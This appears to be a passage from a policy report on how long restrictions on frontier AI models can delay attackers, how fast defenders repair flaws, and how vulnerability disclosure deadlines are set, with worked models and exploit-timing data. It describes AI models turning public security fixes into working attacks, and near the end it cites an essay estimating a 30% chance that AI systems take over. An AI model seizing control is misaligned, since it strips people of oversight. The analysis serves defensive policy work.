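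Laws that require testing cannot work until the tests exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" because its evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not exist yet. The same problem may affect the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Companies can hire an auditor in four weeks, but the auditor needs an agreed standard to audit against.

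An evaluation body takes about a year to become useful, judging by the British one. In April 2023 the UK government announced the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, which published its first test results in May 2024. Binding rules usually take longer. A 2009 study by the US Government Accountability Office found that 16 federal rules took about four years on average, with a range of about one year to almost fourteen.

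### Timing the restriction itself

Restrictions also take time to start. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can limit access the day it decides to. A government with emergency powers can act within days, as the Trump administration did when it banned access to Mythos in June 2026. A restriction that needs a new law cannot start until the law takes effect. If open-weight models reach a capability in six months and the law takes effect in 18, it will be a year too late for that capability, although it may still cover the next one.

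That June, an executive order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Thirty days is enough for a prepared team of evaluators to test a model and for many organizations to make their most urgent repairs, but it is less than the 43 days the median organization needs to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Access could also be shorter than 30 days, and evaluators may use all of it to find out what the model can do. Software makers gain no time unless someone gives them the findings before release.

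| Time | Restrictions that last about this long | Defenses that take about this long |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Z.ai's hold on GLM-5.3's weights (2 weeks); early US government access (up to 30 days) | Critical fixes in hospitals' most important systems (up to 2 weeks); two-thirds of repairs to flaws already under attack (4 weeks) |
| Months | Private weights until an open-weight model catches up (4 to 7 months) | Full repair of a flaw under attack, median organization (43 days); average repair at software companies (53 days); half of hospitals' serious flaws (8 months); a new vaccine, from genome to authorization (11 months) |
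| One to two years | The delay to open releases that some supporters of controls want | First results from a new evaluation body (13 months); vaccinating half of a country's adults (16 months); national wastewater data (17 months); a DNA screening rule, a large respirator order, or most of the SAFE AI Act after passage (18 months each) |
| More than two years | US controls on chip exports to China (since 2022) | Average repair of critical flaws at medium-sized utility sites (2.4 years); an average federal rule (4 years) |

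Toner says that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two. That would cover much of the third row, while the delays AISI measured cover only the first row and part of the second.

A defense that takes longer than the restriction lasts can still be ready in time if work starts early enough. The latest safe starting date is when the restriction is likely to fail, minus the time the defense takes. For a defense that takes 18 months and a restriction that lasts six, that date is a year before the restriction begins, when the model may not exist yet. The early forecasts that Toner recommends therefore help slow defenses the most.

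### Why the slowest necessary stage sets the result

When many repairs pass through the same stages, the stage with the least capacity limits how many get finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a software company can use a new model to find 100 flaws a week, and can confirm 40, write fixes for 20 and test 10. During a six-month restriction it finds 2,600 flaws and ships fixes for about 260. If a better model doubles the number of flaws found, the company still ships about 260 fixes. If the company instead doubles its testing staff, it ships about 520, and writing fixes then becomes a limit too.

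Landolt and colleagues find the same pattern when they vary each probability in their model. Attack success and the defender's losses depend most on how quickly the defender writes and tests fixes. Finding flaws may no longer be the constraint for well-staffed software makers, since Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. Firefox also updates itself on most computers. A hospital running an old scanner has neither early fixes of this kind nor automatic updates.

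Only necessary stages count toward the lead time. An operator that can switch off the vulnerable feature or take the machine off the network gets some protection without waiting for a fix. Before accepting a long lead time, a planner should check whether a cruder measure would skip the slow stage.

### Early signs that the defense will not finish

The clearest sign that repair is falling behind is the growing backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws. In Qualys's records, the number of cases still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million over four years. The median repair time stayed at nine days, and organizations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year. The median alone would not have revealed the problem, so planners need to track the backlog as well as repair speed. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys sells automated repair, but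 the growth in the backlog does not depend on his conclusion.

A backlog can also force reporting programs to close. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of two programs, one for the widely used cURL software and one run by the company HackerOne, to more reports than they could handle. Meanwhile, attackers are speeding up. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in the catalog of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0.

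Unspent money is a sign of delay in government-funded defenses. In November 2021 Congress provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity grants. By August 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, the Department of Homeland Security had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories. Some of the money was not yet due, but a six-month restriction that began in November 2021 would have ended long before most of it was distributed.

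Before the restriction starts, a planner can set a deadline for each stage to catch these problems. If protective equipment takes four months to arrive and the restriction is expected to last six, somebody has to sign the order by the end of the second month for the equipment to arrive before the restriction fails.

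## Calculating what a delay is worth

An analyst who has estimated the delay and the deployment rate μ can roughly calculate how much harm a restriction avoids. The amount depends on whether attackers strike once or keep attacking for as long as anything is exposed. Two simple models cover these cases, using invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm.

### Harm that happens once and harm that continues

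In the *one-off model*, attackers exploit everything that is unprotected on the day they gain access, and then stop. The criminals in the hospital example behaved this way. Let H be the harm they would do if nothing were protected, and let a be the date they gain access, in years from now. Protection spreads at the rate μ, so the share still exposed on that date is e^(−μa), and

harm = H · e^(−μa).

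In the *continuing model*, attackers do harm at a rate of 100 a year multiplied by the exposed share, and they never stop. Adding up the harm from date a onward gives

total harm = (100/μ) · e^(−μa).

Suppose H is 100 and a restriction moves the access date from today to six months from now. Fast defenses, with a μ of 2, protect half of the systems in about four months. Slow defenses, with a μ of 0.2, take about three and a half years to do the same.

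| Model | Defenses | Harm without the delay | Harm with the delay | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | Fast (μ = 2) | 100 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| One-off | Slow (μ = 0.2) | 100 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| Continuing | Fast (μ = 2) | 50 | 18.4 | 31.6 |
| Continuing | Slow (μ = 0.2) | 500 | 452.4 | 47.6 |

In both models, the delay avoids 63% of the harm when defenses are fast and 9.5% when they are slow. In the continuing model, however, the absolute saving is larger when defenses are slow. The delay removes the harm attackers would have done in the first six months. With slow defenses, nearly everything is exposed during those months, so the saving is close to the maximum of 50. With fast defenses, the exposed share would have fallen to 37% by the end of the six months, so the saving is smaller. But slow defenses also leave many targets exposed for years after the delay, so more than 90% of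 the harm still happens. Doubling μ from 0.2 to 0.4, with no restriction, would cut the total from 500 to 250.

The choice of model can reverse a decision. Suppose the restriction costs 40. If the harm is one-off, the restriction is worth imposing when defenses are fast but not when they are slow. If the harm continues, the restriction is worth imposing when defenses are slow but not when they are fast. A self-spreading program that hits every unrepaired machine within days is close to the one-off case, and monthly extortion is close to the continuing one.

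Both models assume that the restriction does not slow the defenders. If defenders need the restricted model and their μ falls from 2 to 1 for the six months, the one-off saving drops from 63 to 39. Both models also assume that the restriction delays every attacker. If it delays only some, the estimate should include only the harm those attackers would do.

### The chance that defenders finish first

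Nobody knows the access date in advance, so Commey's welfare model, the source of the substitute routes described earlier, treats it as random. In the model, a developer has finished an AI system useful for both attack and defense, and three groups want it. Sophisticated adversaries will look for a substitute if they cannot get the original. Opportunistic adversaries misuse it mainly when access is easy. Defenders are many scattered software maintainers and organizations.

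The developer has four options. It can keep the model on its own servers for approved users, which Commey calls *controlled access*. It can give the model to selected defenders for a fixed period before publishing the weights, which creates a *defender-first window*. It can publish the weights immediately with safeguards built in, or publish them with minimal restrictions. For each policy, Commey adds up the yearly benefits, subtracts the yearly harm, and discounts future years. He then subtracts a one-time loss for irreversible effects, such as the permanent circulation of published weights. The yearly harm grows more than proportionally with the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do.

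In the model, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate while a restriction holds. If the adversaries' rate is higher, they have the capability for longer than the defenders do, a problem Commey calls access inversion. In one version of the model, the adversaries' rate depends on how much effort they choose to put in, so the more they value the capability, the sooner they get it.

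A defender-first window works if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before the adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let μ be the defenders' deployment rate, λ_S the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μ · e^(−μt) · dt. The chance that the adversaries still have nothing at that time is e^(−λ_S·t). Multiplying these and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives

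chance of success = μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)·τ)).

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no deadline, and the bracket is the chance that one side has won by the time the window closes. With μ = 2.5, λ_S = 2 and a six-month window, the fraction is 0.556 and the bracket is 0.895, so the defenders' chance of success is about 50%.

| Deployment rate μ | Adversaries' rate λ_S | Window | Chance of success |
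|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 6 months | 50% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 12 months | 55% |
| 5 | 2 | 6 months | 69% |
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 26% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 months | 11% |

Doubling the window from six months to twelve adds only 5 percentage points, because by then one side has usually won. Doubling the deployment rate adds almost 20. A μ of 1 is roughly the pace at which hospitals fixed their serious flaws in Cobalt's data. The bottom row is Commey's example of a nearly empty window. The window lasts a year, but the defenders need two years on average and the adversaries need three months, so the defenders would succeed only one time in nine even if the window were unlimited.

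The same formula gives the expected share of one-off harm that a window avoids when the restriction may leak early. With μ = 2, a six-month restriction that is certain to hold avoids 63 of the 100 units of harm. If adversaries also find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, it avoids an expected 43. The share is the same for continuing harm, because a given delay cuts total harm by the same proportion in both models.

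Commey lists four ways a real window can fail that the formula omits. The selected defenders may cover only some of the systems at risk, their fixes may not work, the rollout may be slow, or the model may leak from one of the defenders. An analyst can adjust for some of this by hand. If the selected defenders cover 40% of the exposed systems and 90% of their fixes hold, a 50% chance means that an expected 18% of the exposed systems are protected in time.

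The answer also depends on λ_S, which nobody has measured. Commey's illustrative value is 0.95 a year. Treating AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months as an average wait gives a λ_S between 1.7 and 3 a year. For a six-month window with μ = 2.5, Commey's value gives a 60% chance of success, and the AISI-based range gives 43% to 52%. The lag is only a rough guide to a particular adversary's wait, for the reasons given earlier.

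### When broad release beats control

If adversaries can find a substitute within weeks, controlled access deprives everyone but them of the model's capabilities. Commey looks for the substitution rate λ_S at which publishing the weights becomes the better policy. He uses a simplified version of the mathematical model in which harm is proportional to what each side can do.

Suppose that sophisticated adversaries would do 100 units of harm over the whole future if they had the model from the first day, discounting later harm at 10% a year. Under controlled access they get a substitute at the rate λ_S, and the discounted harm is 100 · λ_S/(λ_S + 0.1). Control therefore saves

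100 · 0.1/(λ_S + 0.1).

If the adversaries need ten years on average, control saves 50. If they need six months, it saves less than 5. Now let G be the net value of everything else that changes when the developer publishes: the defenders' earlier access and the other benefits of open weights, minus opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss from weights nobody can recall. Publishing is better when G is larger than what control saves, which happens when λ_S is above

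0.1 · (100/G − 1).

With G = 20, the threshold is 0.4 a year, so control is better than publishing only if adversaries need more than two and a half years on average to find a substitute.

Sometimes no such rate exists. If G is zero or negative, because opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss outweighs the benefits, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Someone who fears amateurs with pathogens more than they fear intelligence services could reasonably estimate G this way. If G is 100 or more, publishing is better even if those adversaries would never find a substitute.

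This calculation assigns very little value to delay because it assumes that adversaries do harm at the same rate forever once they have the capability, and that no protection spreads in the meantime unless defenders have the model too. Delay has value only because the calculation discounts later harm. An average wait of six months avoids less than 5% of the harm, compared with 63% for a six-month delay in the continuing model above when defenses were fast. A planner who expects hospitals to keep repairing their systems during the restriction should put control's saving well above Commey's figure, which also raises the threshold.

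### Comparing the four policies by simulation

For the full comparison, Commey returns to the version in which wide gaps do disproportionate harm and solves it numerically. He sets a range for each uncertain input, such as the adversaries' rate, the deployment rate and the amount of opportunistic misuse, and finds the best policy for 2,048 combinations spread evenly across those ranges. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

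Commey chose the ranges to explore the model and did not estimate them from data. The 43.6% figure would be the probability that safeguarded open weights are the right choice only if every point in those ranges were equally likely to describe the real world.

A one-input example shows how much the ranges matter. Suppose only the amount of opportunistic misuse mattered, and safeguarded open weights won whenever it was below 0.6, a threshold invented for this example. Commey's main range runs from 0.10 to 1.40, so safeguarded weights would win across 38% of it. An analyst who thought misuse could not exceed 0.7 would lower the upper limit and get 83% from the same model.

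The real simulation behaves similarly. When Commey sets opportunistic misuse at 0.20, the best defender-first window is zero for most rates of adversary substitution, so the policy amounts to immediate release with safeguards. When he sets it at 1.10, the best window is always two years, the longest the program allows. Commey repeats the analysis with narrower and wider ranges for every input and concludes that the shares depend strongly on the ranges.

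The model's assumptions partly determine the ranking. In all three sets of ranges, the one-time loss from minimally restricted weights is at least as large as the loss from safeguarded ones, which partly explains why the minimal option rarely ranks first. Commey also fixes the order in which the policies produce general benefits and varies only the size of the differences, which he considers the most consequential structural assumption in the model. The simulation is more useful for showing planners which inputs change the ranking, and so what to measure, than for ranking the policies.

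### Testing the assumptions

Commey assumes that an adversary either has an adequate substitute or has none. In practice a weaker model often does part of the job. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models below the frontier could find 95 software flaws that AI systems had already discovered. The best of them found 65 in four passes through the code, at a cost of $128. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, and all ten models together found 84.

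*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported weaker results for three public models, each of which had three attempts at each of six flaws connected with Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, covering three of the six flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in one attempt and Kimi K2 in none. The tests used different flaws and models, and an analyst should expect the overlap to vary this widely.

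Partial access reduces the harm that a restriction can delay. If public models already let attackers do half of the one-off harm, a six-month delay with μ = 2 avoids 32 units instead of 63. If that share were 84/95, the share of flaws that the *HoF-Bench* models found, the delay would avoid only about 7 units. This estimate is probably too low, because finding a flaw is easier than using it. For example, when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it was much weaker than the best American models at turning flaws into attacks.

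The window formula also assumes that the defenders' progress has no effect on the attackers'. In software, defenders' progress helps attackers, because a published fix reveals the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox security fixes, and 8 complete takeovers from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, where it could not see the source code. Attackers do not need a restricted model to do this. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

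Attackers can sometimes find a flaw without seeing the fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. Selected defenders who talk carelessly about a flaw could therefore shorten their own head start.

An example with invented rates shows how much this matters. Suppose that, on average, defenders take 2.4 months to write a fix and another 2.4 months to install it everywhere, while attackers working alone take six months to build an attack. With no deadline, the defenders have a 71% chance of finishing each stage before the attackers succeed, and a 51% chance of finishing both. If the published fix lets attackers build an attack in a month on average, the chance of finishing installation in time drops to 29%, and the overall chance to 21%.

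The dates can be linked in another way if better AI speeds up both sides. Multiplying μ and λ_S by four leaves the fraction μ/(μ + λ_S) unchanged, so defenders would win the same share of races. But AI also speeds up the discovery of flaws, so defenders would lose more races in total. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the arrival of flaws, which defenders repair or attackers exploit. When arrivals, repairs and exploits all ran four times faster, the average number of open flaws stayed the same and successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When only arrivals and exploits sped up, attacks rose to 13.23.

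Constant rates are the easiest assumption to check. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) assumes a constant rate for the installation of fixes. It uses evidence that half of a fix's installations typically happen within about 100 days, which implies a μ of about 2.5. Landolt and colleagues, who use a release game to recommend a 168-day head start for Mythos Preview, also assume constant rates, but for the stages before installation.

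The first half of repairs tends to fit a constant rate, but the rest are slower. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites data from almost 300 companies that fixed half of their flaws within 100 days. At a constant rate they would have fixed three-quarters within 200 days, but this took them 392 days. The formula predicts that 7% of flaws would still be open by then, when in fact 25% were. A restriction of that length would therefore leave 25 units of one-off harm out of 100, rather than the estimated 7.

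*Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Maven, a public repository of Java software components. Half of the flaws had a fix within 65 days of publication. If fixes had arrived at a constant rate with that median, a quarter of the flaws would have had one within 27 days, close to the observed 28. The average would have been 94 days, but it was 215. For software that relied on the flawed component only indirectly, through four intermediate components, the median time to a fix was 676 days. The researchers rejected a constant rate after fitting one to the repair times. Yun and colleagues, who studied more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects, also found that a constant rate underestimates the longest delays.

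The slow repairs matter most when harm continues. In the continuing model, the total harm without a restriction is the yearly harm multiplied by the average time to protection, so an average of 215 days means 2.3 times as much harm as an average of 94. Nearly all the extra harm comes after a six-month restriction has ended. A planner with records of past repairs can avoid the problem by reading the share still unprotected at the expected access date from those records instead of fitting a rate.

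Assuming a constant rate for the adversaries causes the opposite error in short windows, because it implies that some substitutes arrive almost at once. If a rival needs exactly six months, defenders with μ = 2.5 have a 71% chance of finishing first, compared with 50% when six months is only the average.

### What the formulas leave out

Delay can also be valuable because people learn during it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that nobody can withdraw once it is in use. People learn about its dangers both by using it and by waiting, and holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the evidence is bad. Commey's model doesn't include this option, because the developer commits to a policy at the start and never revises it.

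Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 500 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10%. Publishing now is worth 0.9 · 100 − 0.1 · 500 = 40 on average, so a developer who had to decide today would publish. If six months of testing would settle the question and cost 5, waiting and publishing only if the model is safe is worth 0.9 · 100 − 5 = 85 on average. The delay is therefore worth 45, even if defenders fix nothing in that time. This value disappears if nobody does the testing, or if a rival publishes an equivalent model before the results arrive.

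Finally, the analyst has to supply the loss from a catastrophe. Commey's model treats it as a one-time loss and ranks policies given that number, but doesn't provide a way to estimate it. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* shows how uncertain such a number is. It estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. It assumes that such a pandemic would kill about 30 million people and that the added chance is "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An added chance of exactly 0.1% would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, and an average of 100,000 would require about 0.33%. If the danger were constant, a three-month delay would prevent 25,000 deaths on average at the higher estimate and 7,500 at the lower.

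The essay values the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, yet its author thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. This is because the author separately estimates a roughly 30% chance that AI systems take over, and expects open weights to reduce that chance by helping outside safety researchers and alerting the public. Someone who accepted the estimate of deaths but thought a takeover very unlikely would reach the opposite conclusion.

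Planners who cannot agree on how much harm a release would do can calculate the amount at which their decision would change. If a three-month restriction costs $5 billion, it breaks even if release would do $20 billion of harm a year. At $1 million a life, the low end of the essay's range, that is 20,000 expected deaths a year, or an added chance of about 0.07% a year of a pandemic that kills 30 million. Planners who disagree about whether the added chance is 0.1% or 0.33% can still agree that it is above 0.07%.

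## Choosing the length: the example of vulnerability disclosure

Software security researchers have decades of experience choosing how long an imperfect restriction should last. A researcher who finds a flaw usually keeps it secret while the software's maker repairs it, knowing that somebody else may find it in the meantime, and then publishes it. This practice is called *coordinated disclosure*. There are now standard lengths for the secrecy period, economic theory about them, and some evidence of how deadlines change behavior.

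### How coordinated disclosure works

The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer group that maintains the software, and sets a date for publishing the details, usually 90 days later. If the vendor releases a fix sooner, researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users can install it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after the report even if no fix exists.

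Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, adopted a version called "90 + 30" in 2021. A vendor had 90 days to ship a fix. If it did, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. A vendor that was nearly finished on day 90 could ask for a grace period of up to 14 days. Without a fix or a grace period, Project Zero published the details on day 90.

The timetable is much shorter if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero gave vendors seven days in such cases. Once attackers know about a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps it from the potential victims, who could otherwise switch off the vulnerable feature or look for signs of a break-in.

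### Embargoes among many companies

Some flaws affect products from many companies, which then agree to an *embargo*, keeping the flaws secret until a shared date. Two embargoes on flaws in Intel processors lasted about seven months each, though information leaked during one of them.

The first covered Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let a program read memory belonging to other programs. A Project Zero researcher reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and the companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. But Linux developers were preparing their defense against Meltdown in public, and outsiders asked why they were rushing to make such a large change when it would slow computers down. The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on January 2, and the companies published the next day, six days early. Some smaller operating-system projects had heard about the flaws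 only in late December, and Intel had not told the US government's cybersecurity agency.

On the day Meltdown became public, researchers at KU Leuven reported a related flaw, Foreshadow, to Intel. This time the Linux developers worked on a private mailing list and released their changes on the agreed date, August 14, 2018. Foreshadow stayed secret slightly longer than Meltdown had. The comparison suggests that an embargo's safety depends on both its length and whether outsiders can see the defensive work.

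An embargo with more participants is also more likely to leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each organization independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in any month. An embargo among five organizations would then last seven months without a leak about 70% of the time, and one among 20 about 25% of the time. A planner who admits more defenders to protect more people may therefore have to accept a shorter embargo.

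### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the deadline as a way to influence the vendor. A public body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to wait before publishing a vulnerability, and the vendor then decides when to release a fix. The vendor pays for the fix, but its customers suffer most of the damage from attacks, so without a deadline it typically releases the fix later than would be best for society. The public body can make the vendor hurry by shortening the wait, but publishing immediately would expose customers before the vendor could respond.

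A simplified example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose that fixing a flaw within t months costs the vendor 36/t units, because faster fixes are more expensive. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers find it themselves and cost customers 1 unit a month. Once it is public, attackers cost customers 16 units a month until it is fixed. The vendor bears a quarter of its customers' losses through lost business, and it chooses the date of the fix that minimizes its own costs. Customers install the fix immediately.

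| Deadline | Fix ships after | Repair cost | Customers' losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 3 months | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| None | 12 months | 3 | 12 | 15 |

With no deadline, the vendor takes a year to release a patch. A six-month deadline halves that time and gives the lowest total cost to the vendor and its customers. If the deadline is shorter than three months, the vendor misses it, because hurrying further would cost the vendor more than its share of the extra losses. Customers then suffer losses from attacks between the disclosure and the patch.

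The best deadline depends on how dangerous the secret period is. If AI makes attackers four times as likely to find the flaw themselves, so that customers lose 4 units a month during secrecy, the best deadline falls from six months to three. If AI also cuts the cost of hurrying to a quarter, it falls to a month and a half.

Arora and colleagues also find that a longer protected period does not always lead to a better fix. Defenders may likewise not use the extra months of a longer restriction on an AI model to work more carefully.

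Evidence from vendors supports the claim that publication makes them work faster. In a 2010 paper in *Information Systems Research*, Arora, Telang and two colleagues studied when vendors released fixes for flaws recorded by CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a fix was almost two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. However, the study measures the effect of publication itself, not of a deadline still weeks away.

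Project Zero's records are more direct evidence about deadlines. Vendors took about 80 days on average to fix the flaws it reported in 2018 and 52 days in 2021, and by 2021 they almost never missed the deadline. There is no comparison group, so the faster fixes could partly reflect general improvements in how vendors release updates. Both sources also cover vendors that could fix the problem themselves, and a deadline is unlikely to speed up a hospital that has no staff to install the fix.

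### What a secret window needs

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions under which secrecy gives defenders a head start:

- Attackers do not already know about the flaw.
- The vendor can fix it before somebody else finds it independently.
- Turning a published fix into an attack takes longer than getting the fix to users.

Before the recent advances in AI, a software flaw could be kept secret for 90 days with a fairly low risk that someone else would find it. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined a private stock of attack tools and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws those tools used within a year. The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records to put the yearly figure at 15% to 20%. At a constant rate, these estimates imply a roughly 1% to 5% chance of rediscovery over 90 days.

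AI makes those estimates too low for any flaw that a widely available model can find. In the HoF-Bench test, models below the frontier together found most of the flaws that other AI systems had discovered. The test did not measure how soon attackers would look in the right place, so it does not provide a new yearly rate. But the result makes it unwise to assume that a flaw reported by only one researcher will stay unknown to others.

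### How AI shortens the time from fix to attack

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, but turning that information into an attack used to take scarce expertise. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how long this took. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used. A public attack on the flaw known as Citrix Bleed took about two weeks in 2023. Of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant analyzed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

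Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then measured how quickly Mythos Preview could do the same. This study is the source of the company's finding that the model built attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. The first working attack took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes changes to its source code before it ships them to users, and the median gap for these fixes was 19 days.

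Mythos Preview's eight Windows takeovers cost about $2,000 each on average. For comparison, Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

These tests left out some of the work of a real attack. The Firefox test ran the browser's JavaScript engine without the full browser's other protections, and the Windows attacks assume the intruder can already run programs on the machine. For more than half of the fixes, Mythos Preview also failed to build an attack. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Opus 4.8, built two of the Firefox attacks with its safeguards off and none of the Windows ones. On this evidence, restricting Mythos Preview in June kept a useful capability from attackers.

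By October an open-weight model could do much of the same work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out. The model compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. In each case, a user would have lost a file from their computer just by visiting a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took no more than 48 hours.

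The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. A first attacker would face some of those costs, while later attackers could reuse the setup. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues caution that attempts with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

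They recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and shorten the time between test versions and public releases. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but a week is still several times longer than the attacks took.

### The move to shorter deadlines

Project Zero was one of two major finders of flaws that changed their disclosure timetables in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now treats the time attackers need after a fix appears as zero, an estimate it considers reasonable though imperfect. On that estimate, the extra 30 days after a fix no longer hide anything from attackers. Under the new policy, Project Zero publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not a fix exists (Zorz 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The deadline drops to 60 days in February 2027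 and to 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a cut in the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. According to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026), the change takes effect in 2027, and Anthropic is making it because AI makes others more likely to find the same flaws.

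An older theoretical paper, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann 2019), points in the same direction. It models a vendor, a hacker and users who differ in how willing they are to install updates. Releasing an update reveals the flaw and endangers everyone who does not install it. Canann concludes that revealing flaws can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. If searching is hard, the update gives the hacker a flaw he would not have found, but if it is easy, he would have attacked anyway, and the update at least protects those who install it. AI makes searching easier, which weakens the case for secrecy.

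Whether vendors can meet a 30-day deadline is less clear. Anthropic reported in May that the serious flaws Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average, which would be well within the deadline. But some volunteer maintainers of open-source software had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Edgescan's 2026 average for software companies is 53 days. If vendors do not speed up, many flaws will become public before a fix exists, like those in the one-month row of the table above. Project Zero's gradual schedule gives it about 11 months to see whether vendors respond to the 60-day deadline before it moves to 30.

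### Moving the decision to the AI developer

If attackers and defenders get the same AI model on the same day, a disclosure deadline no longer gives defenders much of a head start. Landolt and colleagues propose that the AI developer provide the head start instead, by choosing when each side gets the model. They find the best length for it with a game-theoretic model based on their repair times, which appeared earlier in this report.

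The developer first commits to a policy. It can release the new model to everyone immediately, give it only to the defender for a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both sides. The defender and the attacker then compete over the same set of flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action on one flaw per week. The attacker can search for a flaw, build an attack, study a fix that has already shipped, or strike with an attack it has built. It can strike repeatedly, but each strike does less damage as more users install the fix.

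The researchers solve the game backward. They work out each side's best move in the last week, use that to find the best moves in the week before, and so on back to the start. This gives the defender's expected losses under every possible window. The developer chooses the window that maximizes the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay. A game like this, in which one player commits first and anticipates the others' responses, is called a *Stackelberg game*.

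The simulated security experts described earlier estimated the weekly chance of completing each stage. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all five roles: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each received the same benchmark results and technical reports and gave estimates for five successive AI models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The average estimate for building an attack rose from 14% a week with Opus 4.6 to 26% with Mythos Preview.

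Better models do not help the defender much if everyone gets them at the same time. As both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses barely change. The defender must write, test and distribute a fix, and the attacker can skip most of that work.

With two flaws, the best policy for Mythos Preview is to give it to the defender alone for 24 weeks. This lowers attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27, and the defender's losses by about a quarter, from 13.22 to 9.74. One unit of loss is the damage from one week's attack on an unfixed flaw.

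### How much the 24 weeks depends on the inputs

The best length for the window depends largely on the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this cost, so they tried a range of values and chose 0.05 units a week from the part of the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. This choice helps to produce an intermediate answer.

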